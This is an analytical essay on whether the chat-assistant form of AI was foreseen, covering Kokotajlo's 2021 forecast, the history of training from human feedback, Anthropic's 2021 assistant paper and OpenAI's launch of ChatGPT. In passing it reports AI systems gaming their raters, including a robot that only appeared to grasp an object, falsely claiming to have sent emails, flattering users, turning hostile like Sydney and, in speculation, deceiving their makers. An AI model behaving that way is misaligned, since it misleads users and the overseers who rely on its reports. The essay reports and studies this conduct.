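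Kokotajlo anticipated a different complaint, that the story's errors would show poor judgement. He challenged critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021. This is a reasonable defence of his judgement, but it doesn't show how many other people tried to write such a forecast and failed.

The workshop where Kokotajlo wrote the first half of the story is an obvious source of comparisons. AI Impacts (2021) announced it as a two-day online event in June, organised by him and Katja Grace. Participants would write plausible histories of the future, criticise the implausible parts of each other's and revise them. In a short example posted under the announcement, AI generates irresistible ideologies. Universities fill up with ideologues, small civil wars break out, and chip-making declines because researchers can no longer think clearly. The example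 gives no dates and describes no product.

There seems to be no proper group of other scenarios to compare this forecast with. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the organisation had run two small workshops by October 2021, had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of scenarios, and published only some of them.

Other stories from 2021 are nearly as hard to score. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, imagined machine learning running factories, investing people's savings and managing swarms of drones, until humans no longer understand their own economy. He also imagined AI assistants helping to write code, which was a good guess. But the story has no timetable, and he deliberately made alignment harder, and society more competent, than he expected. Edouard Harris's *AI takeoff story*, on which Kokotajlo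 gave feedback, begins with a premise about capability, in which researchers discover that simple models get smarter as developers add data and computing power.

Few people seem to have written forecasts that gave as many details and dates as Kokotajlo's story, and it would be hard to find 200. That weakens the objection that the story was right by luck, but it also means that nobody can calculate how often such forecasts succeed.

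Thane (2025), a reader impressed by the story, asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions or had just paid attention to the right things before others did. Kokotajlo replied that paying attention to the right things early is the best way to make good predictions. He also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time that the story seemed "about right". If so, some insiders probably had a similar picture of the next few years and never published it. But he was recalling friendly comments nearly four years later, and saying that a long story seems about right doesn't mean endorsing every claim in it.

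Admirers may also overstate how hard the forecast was. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that "He got it all right" before listing exceptions such as the propaganda. Alexander was helping to write the sequel, so he was not neutral. He also writes that in 2021 only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI, but the day after publishing his story, Kokotajlo noted that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users and a market worth $420 million a year. Those chatbots were less capable than GPT-3, but they were evidence that people would pay to chat with a machine. On Arb's scale, the prediction that large developers would make chatbots looks like a 3 out of 5 for difficulty, though the full sequence from chatbots through notes-to-self to working assistants deserves a higher score.

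The published story also leaves out its most extreme chapter, in which Kokotajlo's draft has AI take over in 2027. He found that part difficult and confusing to write, so he posted the earlier years first and never finished it. He later worried that readers who expected slow progress had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading. *AI 2027*, the sequel he and his colleagues published in April 2025, is a fairer test of his forecasting skill, because people chose to track it before they knew how it would turn out.

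## Who foresaw instruction tuning and the trained assistant persona?

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic foresaw both instruction tuning and the trained assistant persona, largely because they were building them. In May 2020, OpenAI suggested that a text predictor would need some other kind of training to become a useful assistant. In December 2021, Anthropic described a general chat assistant it was already running. Among outsiders, Kokotajlo came closest. Many of GPT-3's first users expected instead that people would get better at writing prompts.

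### Prompts as programs

GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. To get a translation, a user could type several French sentences with their English versions and then a French sentence on its own. People called writing such inputs "prompt programming". Users imagined a document that would contain the text they wanted and then wrote its opening. Someone who wanted a simple summary could introduce a passage by writing that a second grader had asked what it meant. For a parody of a famous author, it helped to write the first two or three sentences, because otherwise GPT-3 might switch to reviewing the author's novels.

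Small changes to a prompt made a big difference to GPT-3's performance. It did much better at arithmetic when the numbers had commas in them. For French-to-English translation, giving it ten examples worked worse than just labelling the two languages, apparently because the examples looked like a story to continue. When GPT-3 failed at a task, it was often because nobody had found the right prompt yet.

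In the summer of 2020, it was reasonable to expect that skilled people would write prompts and everyone else would use the results. At least one experienced user wondered whether GPT-3 needed further training, since it already seemed able to do whatever the training would teach. There was even some evidence that further training made the model worse. The text game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 further trained on adventure stories, many of them badly written, and that version was worse than the original at most other things.

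A prompt could also make GPT-3 act as an assistant. One of the ready-made prompts that OpenAI supplied with it introduced a conversation with an AI assistant that was "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". Hundreds of millions of people would later talk to recognisably the same character, but GPT-3 produced it only when prompted to. Otherwise, it continued whatever text it was given.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the May 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested in its limitations section that training models only to predict text would probably run into limits. It noted that this training treats every word as equally important, and that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better understood as taking actions toward a goal than as making predictions. One remedy it suggested was to learn the training objective from people. The paper thus forecast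 the method used to train ChatGPT two and a half years before ChatGPT was released, though it mentioned assistants only in passing.

### From backflips to summaries

The method they had in mind came from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train agents on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to score the agent's attempts. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

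Researchers also found that an agent could learn to look good to the person judging it. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

The 2017 paper was about control, and nobody could have predicted from it that the method would lead to a chat assistant. Leike's 2018 proposal, which described a user and an agent, extended the idea to almost any task. In September 2019 OpenAI applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The company said it wanted to bring safety techniques closer to the general problem of machines talking to humans. This was one of the clearest statements of direction from 2019, although the tasks were modest. GPT-2 learned to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, and to summarise articles.

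The summaries showed how literally a model can learn from its raters. The raters cared about accuracy and had little time, so the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, which is a safe way to be accurate. Another time, a programming mistake reversed the reward. Because the raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text, still in fluent English.

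A year later OpenAI trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts, and worked more closely with its raters. Summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on human feedback beat the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The researchers wrote that the method could work wherever people can compare two samples, and listed dialogue as their first example.

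| Year | What the model produced | What people judged | Amount of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | movements of a simulated robot | pairs of short clips | about 900 comparisons for the backflip |
| 2019 | continuations and summaries | small sets of passages | 5,000 comparisons for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| 2020 | summaries of Reddit posts | pairs of summaries | about 65,000 comparisons |
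| 2022 | replies to any written request | rankings of four to nine replies | about 33,000 requests |

### How OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions

The last row covers InstructGPT, the family of models that became the default on OpenAI's developer interface in January 2022. OpenAI trained them in three steps.

First, about 40 contractors wrote good replies to a range of requests, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them.

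In the second step, the contractors ranked several replies to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model gives each reply *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair in which people preferred reply *a* to reply *b*, the training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) )

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that people will prefer *a*. Suppose the reward model gives a gracious letter of refusal a score of 2 and a curt one a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer the gracious letter is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if they do prefer it and 1.31 if they prefer the curt one, in which case training changes the scores more. Ranking is an efficient use of a contractor's time, because four ranked replies give six pairs and nine give 36.

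In the third step, the model from the first step writes replies and trains by reinforcement learning to score well. OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO, which John Schulman had developed with colleagues. The reward model is only an imperfect copy of people's judgement, so a model that pursues its scores too hard will find strange replies that score well and read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first step had produced:

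reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) )

Here π is the probability the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. If a reply has become 100 times more likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, and the reply has to be good enough to outweigh it. Some versions also continued training on ordinary text prediction, because this stage had made the model slightly worse at certain standard tests.

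The results settled much of the 2020 argument about prompts. Raters preferred the tuned 175-billion-weight model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. Together with raters' preference for the 1.3-billion-weight model over plain GPT-3, this suggests that skillful prompting had partly made up for missing training.

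Little in OpenAI's data suggested that chat would be the winning form. Most of the requests came from customers trying earlier versions of the models. Nearly half the requests were for a piece of writing, and only about 8% were chat. But the customers were using a text box for single requests, so these figures may only show what that box was good for.

Other groups developed instruction tuning without asking people to rank replies. In September 2021, Google researchers took about 60 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and judging whether a review is positive, and rewrote the examples as plain instructions. With no examples in the prompt, their model, FLAN, did better than GPT-3 on most tests of task types that FLAN hadn't been trained on. A month later, the BigScience collaboration released T0, which used the same idea and often matched GPT-3 with about a sixteenth as many weights.

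FLAN and T0 show that several teams expected instructions to replace elaborate prompts, but those teams had a narrower idea of what people would ask for. Academic datasets mostly contain questions whose answers are easy to mark, while OpenAI's customers wanted drafts and ideas. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data for comparison, and its raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to those models' replies nearly four times out of five.

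### Anthropic's assistant of December 2021

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the eventual product than any of these. Anthropic was less than a year old, and its researchers wanted a text-based assistant that could help with any task. They thought the best way to study alignment was to try to build one. Most earlier work had dealt with specialised systems, single techniques or theory. The researchers thought that if a problem can be tackled directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so", and until recently the excuse had been that there was no general AI to practise on.

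Users had open-ended written conversations with Anthropic's assistant. They could paste in documents or code, and the assistant could reply at similar length. By default it offered two replies and the user picked the more helpful and honest one, so the same screen served as both the product and the tool for collecting feedback.

Askell and colleagues wanted the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they spelled out what this meant in practice:

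- A helpful assistant tries to do the task concisely, and asks a follow-up question if it needs to know more. It should also redirect a misguided request. If someone wants to build a website in assembly language, which is a very low-level way to program, it might suggest another approach.
- An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. It also has to be honest about its own abilities, which is more than sounding like a humble expert.
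- A harmless one avoids being offensive and politely refuses to help build a bomb, ideally even when the user disguises the request.

They acknowledged that these aims conflict when a user wants help with something harmful, and that people and cultures differ about what counts as harm. Whoever deployed the assistant would have to take responsibility for the choice.

The first version of the character required no training. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant, about 4,600 words, and put them before each new conversation, which the model continued in the same manner. The researchers had written them casually, before designing any tests. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. They seemed to generalise from the assistant's overall personality.

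At a typical four tokens (words or pieces of words) for every three words, a prompt of that length would fill about three-quarters of the 8,192 tokens that these models could take in at once. Askell and colleagues removed the need for it with a method they called context distillation. Given the prompt *C*, the original model assigns each possible following text *X* a probability P(*X* | *C*). The researchers trained a copy of the model to assign the same probabilities without seeing *C*, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The copy then behaved as if the 14 conversations were always in its prompt. This worked better than training the model on the text of the prompt.

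They tested seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion weights. The prompt made the models better at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, and larger models improved more. It made small models worse at other tasks such as coding, probably because it confused them, but barely affected the largest ones. A company could therefore turn a large model into a well-behaved assistant with almost no loss of capability.

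The paper also compared two ways to train a model further, imitating good examples and learning which of two examples people prefer. Learning from preferences worked much better when quality came in many degrees, as it does with summaries. The two methods differed little when an answer was simply right or wrong, as when a program either passes its tests or fails. Most letters of refusal vary by degrees of quality, so this was a good reason to expect that assistants would learn from people's preferences.

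Human preferences are expensive to collect, so the researchers first trained their preference model on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had reversed. The model then needed far fewer human comparisons to learn its real task, and the improvement was clear even with only 500 pairs.

Almost exactly a year before ChatGPT, the paper described three of the five features: free-form conversation, one general model, and a consistent, helpful character. It did not predict a free public website or say how many people would want an assistant, and its assistant could only talk. Askell and colleagues also anticipated a fault, worrying that a model imitating a helpful assistant might falsely imply that it could book a flight.

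### Why chat was the easier thing to teach

Early versions of ChatGPT had that fault. Schulman recalled in Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that the models would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber. OpenAI fixed much of this with surprisingly little data, about 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it couldn't do such things. The models then gave accurate answers about other limits that the examples hadn't covered.

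Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, came to chat through question answering. His team had built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked things up on the web. People who get an answer usually want to ask something else, and sometimes the model should ask what they meant, so after the first version it was clear to him that the next one should be conversational. Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but he thought of them as more for fun, since they would play a character and couldn't help him tidy up his code.

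He also found that chat was a better target for training. Instruction-following models had grown out of base models, so their task was roughly to complete a text in a nice or helpful way. He told Patel that this confused both the model and the people who had to write and rate the examples. Given half of an angry letter to a landlord, for example, a rater would have to decide whether "helpful" meant finishing the letter, making it calmer or giving advice about tenancy law. In a chat, the assistant replies to the user, and people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so the raters agreed more and the model's personality was more coherent.

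This explanation came after the event, from someone with good reason to think the chat format mattered, but it fits Anthropic's result, in which a few conversations conveyed a whole manner of behaving. It also suggests that the robots and talking computers of earlier science fiction helped in a way their writers hadn't planned, by teaching the raters what to expect.

Few people outside the laboratories could have known in 2021 that conversation makes training easier. A forecaster could guess that users would like conversation, as Apple and Microsoft had, but researchers discovered the training benefit by trying it both with and without conversation. Schulman himself was unsure about language models after GPT-2, and moved his team to them only after GPT-3. He thought an outsider with access to the right base model could have built something fairly close to ChatGPT, but only through several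 rounds of training and correcting the model's own replies.

### Was the assistant an invented character?

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had earlier criticised Cotra's biological anchors, argued in the essay *the void* (2025) that the assistant was a fictional character that Anthropic's researchers had more or less made up in 2021.

nostalgebraist argued that to predict the next words of a speech or a forum post, a base model has to work out what sort of person is writing. It has plenty of evidence about real people and well-known characters. But no general AI assistant existed in 2021, so the model had to write a character that nobody had met. The 14 conversations showed a polite helper but gave very little idea of what it wanted or why it was so willing to help, a gap nostalgebraist called the void.

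One reader of *the void* compared it to writing a dialogue with a partner in which you play an alien called a xyzzy. You may know about the xyzzy's planet and how its species evolved, but when your partner asks about its favourite video game, you have to invent an answer and then build on it.

According to the essay, later models have filled the gap with what people write about AI, including transcripts of earlier chatbots and safety researchers' many descriptions of AI systems that deceive their makers. A forecast of a treacherous assistant could then help to produce one.

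Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but not with this last step. He simplified the question to two possible characters, one good and one bad. More writing about dangerous AI might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four in the odds. Later training shifts the odds vastly more, so it determines which character the user meets. Another reader of *the void* replied that later training acts only on behaviour the developers can see during training. Many different characters, including a deceptive one, would behave well there, and the background text might still determine which of them the model learns.

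The pseudonymous writer janus thought transcripts of earlier chatbots had more influence than essays about risk. Janus's example was Sydney, the hostile and emotional character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes showed in early 2023. If developers punish every mention of Sydney, a later model may learn to hide what it knows. Janus thought it would be better to let the model discuss Sydney and explain how it differs.

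Several people objected that there is nothing special about the void. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and forecasting, pointed out that being "Richard" doesn't tell him what to think of an essay either. He consults his beliefs about himself, such as that he is polite, and a child may want to be polite before knowing what that involves. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, added that people play several characters in one body when they improvise on stage or change how they speak in different company. The comparison is limited because a person also gets hungry and lonely, and these underlying needs shape the character.

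Anthropic's own later account gives its researchers less credit for invention. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns from text to simulate a huge range of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. They don't present the idea as new, and they list *the void* among its sources. But the emphasis is different, since Anthropic's shorter announcement, *persona selection model*, describes human-like behaviour as the default and adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

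Some odd mistakes support this. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, which no developer would have asked it to say. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that the training makes a malicious character more likely, since such a character would sabotage a program. When the user openly asked for insecure code, the broader change disappeared. The same reasoning could explain why 30 examples were enough to teach ChatGPT some modesty.

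Flattery is harder to attribute, because both ordinary text and later training can evidently produce it. In tests that Anthropic published in 2022, models agreed with the user's stated opinions about as often before reinforcement learning as after it, so they seem to have learned much of this behavior from ordinary text. But in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' ratings.

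It isn't clear how long the idea of a single character will remain useful. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains, and a reader of *the persona selection model* thought it especially important to find out what happens as developers do more reinforcement learning. In April 2026 nostalgebraist wrote that assistant personas seemed to be getting less coherent, but called these observations subjective. Developers have also written much longer descriptions of the character they want, and Chris Leong, another commenter on the essay, thought there was less of a void as a result.

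### Predicting a form and creating it

If Anthropic's researchers invented the assistant, it seems odd to praise them for foreseeing it, because announcing a plan and carrying it out shows ability more than foresight. For people already talking to a general chat assistant, predicting that one was possible would have rated a 1 or 2 for difficulty on Arb's scale.

But plans can fail, and of the household robot and the language-understanding agent among OpenAI's 2016 goals, only the agent became a product. The people who built GPT-3's prompts and InstructGPT were also describing forms they could create, but neither was the one the public took up. A working prototype shows that a form is possible, but not that anyone will release it or want it.

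Also, OpenAI, not Anthropic, released the first hugely popular assistant. That makes the 2021 paper look more like a forecast, since Anthropic didn't control what a competitor did. But the two companies were hardly independent. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had worked on the 2017 backflip research at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, and OpenAI borrowed the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" from Askell and colleagues for its InstructGPT paper.

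OpenAI would very probably have built a chat assistant without the paper. It already had the training method, and question answering had led Schulman's team to conversation. DeepMind published its own chat assistant, Sparrow, in September 2022, which also learned from human feedback. Since so many groups were heading the same way, Anthropic deserves some credit for predicting the chat format but not much for causing it. The essay's claim of authorship is more convincing for the assistant's character. Another group might have chosen different virtues, or presented the assistant as a search tool without a personality, and later models learned from text written by earlier ones. However, the friendly helper had already appeared in OpenAI's ready-made prompt in 2020.

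For someone choosing what to work on in 2021, it didn't matter much whether the paper was a prediction or a plan, because it was public and described the coming product better than the expert surveys, which covered only what AI would be able to do. That person needed no skill at forecasting to read it, but would have had to guess that it mattered more than the many other papers laboratories published that year.

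## Did the people who built ChatGPT expect it to succeed?

Most of them expected a modest success at best. Before the launch, OpenAI's staff guessed in an internal Slack poll how many people would use ChatGPT, and most guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

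What OpenAI's staff expected is a good test of whether the form AI takes is harder to foresee than its capability. Outside forecasters, such as those in Steinhardt's contest, had to guess what AI would be able to do, but the staff had worked with ChatGPT's underlying model for most of a year and knew its abilities better than any outsider. Any surprise they felt was therefore mainly about the product, who could get it, or how many people wanted it.

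### How the chatbot came about

OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot before it opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020, but thought its models weren't good enough, Altman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. It sold access to the model partly because it couldn't work out what product to build and hoped somebody else would, he said in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025). The only real businesses he could remember from that time used GPT-3 to write advertising copy. But many developers went to the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out prompts, simply to talk to the model, even though it was "terrible at chat".

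ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a question-answering system that Schulman's team built. In early 2022 the team began a conversational successor based on GPT-3.5, which had just finished training. One original aim was better training. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, explains that the team liked conversation because people's replies would constantly point out the model's mistakes. Schulman told Patel that the chatbot soon proved good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, but the team later played this down because the model had already learned so much.

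GPT-4 finished training that August. Its early versions sometimes made things up or gave unhinged answers, but they were so impressive that people "forgot about chat for a little while", as Schulman put it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, similarly said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that whenever OpenAI has a new model, the staff focus on it and see only flaws in the previous one. By the autumn of 2022 they were comparing their chatbot with GPT-4, while the public would compare it with Siri or have nothing to compare it with.

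Early testers gave OpenAI little reason to expect the chatbot to be a hit. Some didn't know what to talk to it about. Schulman told Berkeley's news service that 30 or 40 friends and family members basically liked it, but nobody raved. The Verge puts this group at about 50 and reports that roughly 10% used the chatbot every day. But two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman remembers about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay, so he may have been thinking of a different group.

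OpenAI also considered narrower products, including tools for meetings, writing and coding. It tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. Lenny Distilled quotes Nick Turley, who later ran ChatGPT, as saying that whenever the team tested a more specialised idea, people wanted to use it for "all this other stuff". Someone testing a tool for taking minutes could ask it for a letter of complaint, and the underlying model would write one.

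OpenAI spent part of 2022 pursuing the same mistaken idea as Negroponte, Drexler and the bot builders of 2016, that each job would have its own program. Schulman argued for keeping the product general, and the testers' behaviour supported him. OpenAI could watch one general assistant beat a set of specialised ones on a small scale, so nobody had to foresee it.

### A demonstration that was supposed to last a month

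By November OpenAI had several reasons to release the chatbot, and hardly any depended on it becoming popular. Brockman wanted to test the company's servers before GPT-4 came out. Altman thought releasing GPT-4 and the chat interface on the same day would feel to the public like a machine passing the Turing test, so he preferred to introduce the interface first with a weaker model. OpenAI hoped users would report problems it didn't know about. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* quotes an account in which Altman also hoped to beat a competitor to market, while managers told staff not to call the release a product launch.

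Turley said on BG2Pod that ChatGPT was free because OpenAI planned to wind it down after a month. Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT* counts the lack of a waiting list among the product's "accidental decisions". OpenAI had made developers apply for access to GPT-3 in 2020, and earlier in 2022 it had made people queue for its image generator, DALL-E 2. It would probably have limited access again if it had expected millions of users. Free, immediate access contributed a great deal to ChatGPT's growth, and OpenAI seems to have chosen it partly because it expected little demand.

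The team cancelled its Thanksgiving holiday and spent the last two weeks before launch preparing, mostly by trying to provoke bad responses from the system. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model for science, after users found that its output included made-up research. OpenAI's team expected the public to respond with indifference or contempt. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the OpenAI Podcast that there was still "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch.

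A passage quoted by Willison (2023) gives a different account of the staff's guesses from The Verge's. In it, employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. There may have been two polls, or the person who remembered the bets may have missed or forgotten the guess of a million. Either way, the typical answer in the Slack poll was too low by a factor of at least 20. The same passage reports that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice that ChatGPT had launched.

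Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours of the launch, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. Brockman recalled that one of the worst bottlenecks was the login system.

### Different memories of the same autumn

OpenAI's leaders have since given different accounts of what they expected.

| Person | What he says he expected | What surprised him |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | People wanted dialogue, so the chatbot would do well | The scale: he had expected about a tenth of the attention |
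| Greg Brockman | He didn't know if it would work | People loved GPT-3.5, when he had expected them to wait for GPT-4 |
| John Schulman | People would find it intuitive, and it would gain a following | Its mainstream popularity |
| Nick Turley | A demonstration from which the team would learn what people wanted in an assistant | How big it became |

Brockman told Forbes in early 2023 that "None of us were that enamored by it", speaking of ChatGPT. That can't be literally true of everyone, since Schulman and Altman both pushed for the release. Willison quotes the remark alongside Altman's launch-day announcement, which said that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think". Altman wrote this before he knew the outcome, so it is better evidence than any later interview. But he could believe in language interfaces without expecting this one to take off, and in the same announcement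 he called it an early demo with many limitations. According to Forbes, Altman had also gone along with shelving the chatbot that autumn in favour of specialised products, and changed course only when those failed to catch on inside the company.

Their memories conflict on simpler matters too. Two of the researchers told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and settled on the date two weeks before the end of November. Altman remembers settling the argument himself by saying "Let's do it", and thinks this was shortly after Thanksgiving, which would have left less than a week before the launch. Rachitsky describes a ten-day sprint. Because they disagree about who made the decision and when, their recollections of private doubts and hopes may also be unreliable.

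Altman and Brockman both thought people would eventually want to talk to a general model, but they differed over how good the model had to be first. Brockman said in 2026 that he had expected a product like ChatGPT to take off once it ran on GPT-4. He called this his "prediction error". He knew what GPT-3.5 could do but misjudged how useful it would be to people who had never used anything better. Altman said that most colleagues feared GPT-3.5 would impress nobody.

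The tests were also badly suited to predicting demand. Schulman gave Manke three reasons for ChatGPT's popularity: it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, it made things up somewhat less, and people learned how to use it by seeing what others had done with it. Fifty people trying a chatbot privately can't show the third effect. The testers who didn't know what to say to the chatbot might have enjoyed it more after a week of seeing the recipes, poems and repaired code that other people had got from it.

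### Why had nobody else built it?

Altman was puzzled that outsiders hadn't built a chat assistant first. At an event in San Francisco in January 2023, he said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months. He said he had kept telling them that people wanted dialogue and urging them to build it, but they never quite did. Schulman's account makes this more puzzling, because he told Patel that an instruction-following model OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT if someone had put a chat interface on it, though it was less factually accurate and less reliable about its own limits.

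Critics offered the simpler explanation that OpenAI's own rules had been the obstacle. OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before launch, and had considered open-ended products especially risky since 2020. Its guidelines were much more permissive for bots with a narrow job, such as customer service, than for bots that would talk about anything. Those guidelines are no longer on OpenAI's site, so it is hard to establish exactly what they prohibited and when, but at least one case shows how OpenAI applied them.

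In 2020 the game designer Jason Rohrer opened Project December, a website where people paid a few dollars to talk to chatbots that ran on GPT-3. Users could create their own chatbot by describing a character and giving a sample of how it spoke. Joshua Barbeau used the site to simulate conversations with his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. When the San Francisco Chronicle published an article about him in July 2021, Rohrer expected more visitors and asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to The Register, OpenAI told him to stop users from creating their own chatbots, to filter the output and to monitor conversations for misuse. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI cut off his access that September.

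Altman's complaint and the critics' explanation can both be right. A chief executive can urge developers to build chatbots while colleagues who review applications reject the most open-ended ones. OpenAI also had reasons to treat its own product differently. ChatGPT had one character, which OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests. Project December let users write any character for a model without that training. OpenAI could also monitor how people used its own website, and monitoring users was one of the things Rohrer wouldn't do. By March 2023, OpenAI had stopped reviewing customers' products before launch because it trusted its automated monitoring more.

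The rules can't be the only reason, because they didn't apply to companies that had their own models. One such company, Character.AI, opened a free public website in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Its users talked to thousands of invented characters and imitations of famous people, mostly for fun. The site became popular, but much less popular than ChatGPT, which suggests that a helpful general assistant appealed to more people than open conversation alone.

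Cost probably mattered as well. Altman put the computing cost of ChatGPT at "single-digit cents" per interaction, according to Kahn. At two cents a message, a million users who each sent ten messages a week would have cost a developer $200,000 a week, with no income from a free service. OpenAI could afford that for a month's demonstration because Microsoft was paying for much of its computing. A small company that believed Altman about dialogue might still have decided that it couldn't take the risk.

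### The assistants that stayed private

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 it described Meena, a model with 2.6 billion weights trained on social media conversations. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific. The average of those two rates was 79% for Meena and 86% for people. Google said it wasn't releasing a public demonstration because safety and bias were difficult to deal with. Meena's successor, LaMDA, appeared in May 2021 with a demonstration in which it played the planet Pluto and then a paper aeroplane. From August 2022 Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA in an app, where it performed three narrow tasks, including one in which it would only talk about dogs.

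Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who had helped invent the type of neural network behind all these models, worked on the chatbot Meena with Daniel De Freitas. He circulated an internal memo called "Meena Eats the World". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the memo, that Shazeer predicted the chatbot could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Executives refused to release Meena, saying at least once that it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

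Shazeer's memo was only partly right, since chatbots haven't replaced Google's search engine or earned trillions. But he was far closer on adoption than the OpenAI employees who guessed 10,000 users, and he is the clearest case of someone who foresaw both that AI would become a chat assistant and that people would want one. He may get too much credit in hindsight, since nobody would have reported on a memo about a chatbot that failed, and the public knows his memo only through other people's descriptions.

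Google's leaders had heard the forecast and weighed it against the risk to the company. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup because people rely on its answers. His concern proved reasonable in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT often made similar mistakes, but most users forgave them because it was a free research preview.

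Anthropic held back its assistant, Claude, for a different reason. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company explained that it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was releasing Claude now because the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. It had reportedly accepted that keeping quiet would make it harder to raise money. Its reasoning depended on a public assistant attracting enough attention to change what other companies did. But Anthropic may have been thinking mainly of rival laboratories, which would have noticed a good demonstration even if the public hadn't, so its caution doesn't prove that it expected a billion users.

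### Where the surprise lay

The chat format was the part of ChatGPT that surprised insiders least. By mid-2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each built a general model that people could talk to, and some people at OpenAI had wanted such a product for years. They were less sure that it should be a single general assistant, but they learned from their testers before the launch that it should.

How to release their models was more a choice than a forecast for the three companies, and they chose differently for reasons they could explain. OpenAI did not anticipate how much its choice would matter. Developers had been able to use very similar models since January 2022 without attracting much public notice. ChatGPT differed mainly in that it was trained for conversation, had a simple website and was free, so anyone who judged it by the underlying model would have expected another quiet release.

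ChatGPT's adoption surprised nearly everyone, and OpenAI kept underestimating it after the launch. In documents that Kahn saw in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, the company forecast revenue of $200 million for that year and $1 billion for 2024. By the end of 2023, its annualized revenue was over $2 billion. Companies raising money rarely have a reason to forecast too little revenue, so this was probably a sincere mistake.

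ChatGPT's future form was hard to predict even for Turley, who ran what was already the most popular chatbot in the world. In December 2024 he told The Verge that he would be "very surprised" if ChatGPT still looked like a chatbot a year later. By December 2025 it had gained an agent mode, but most people were still typing into a chat window.

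## Were agents foreseen better than chat?

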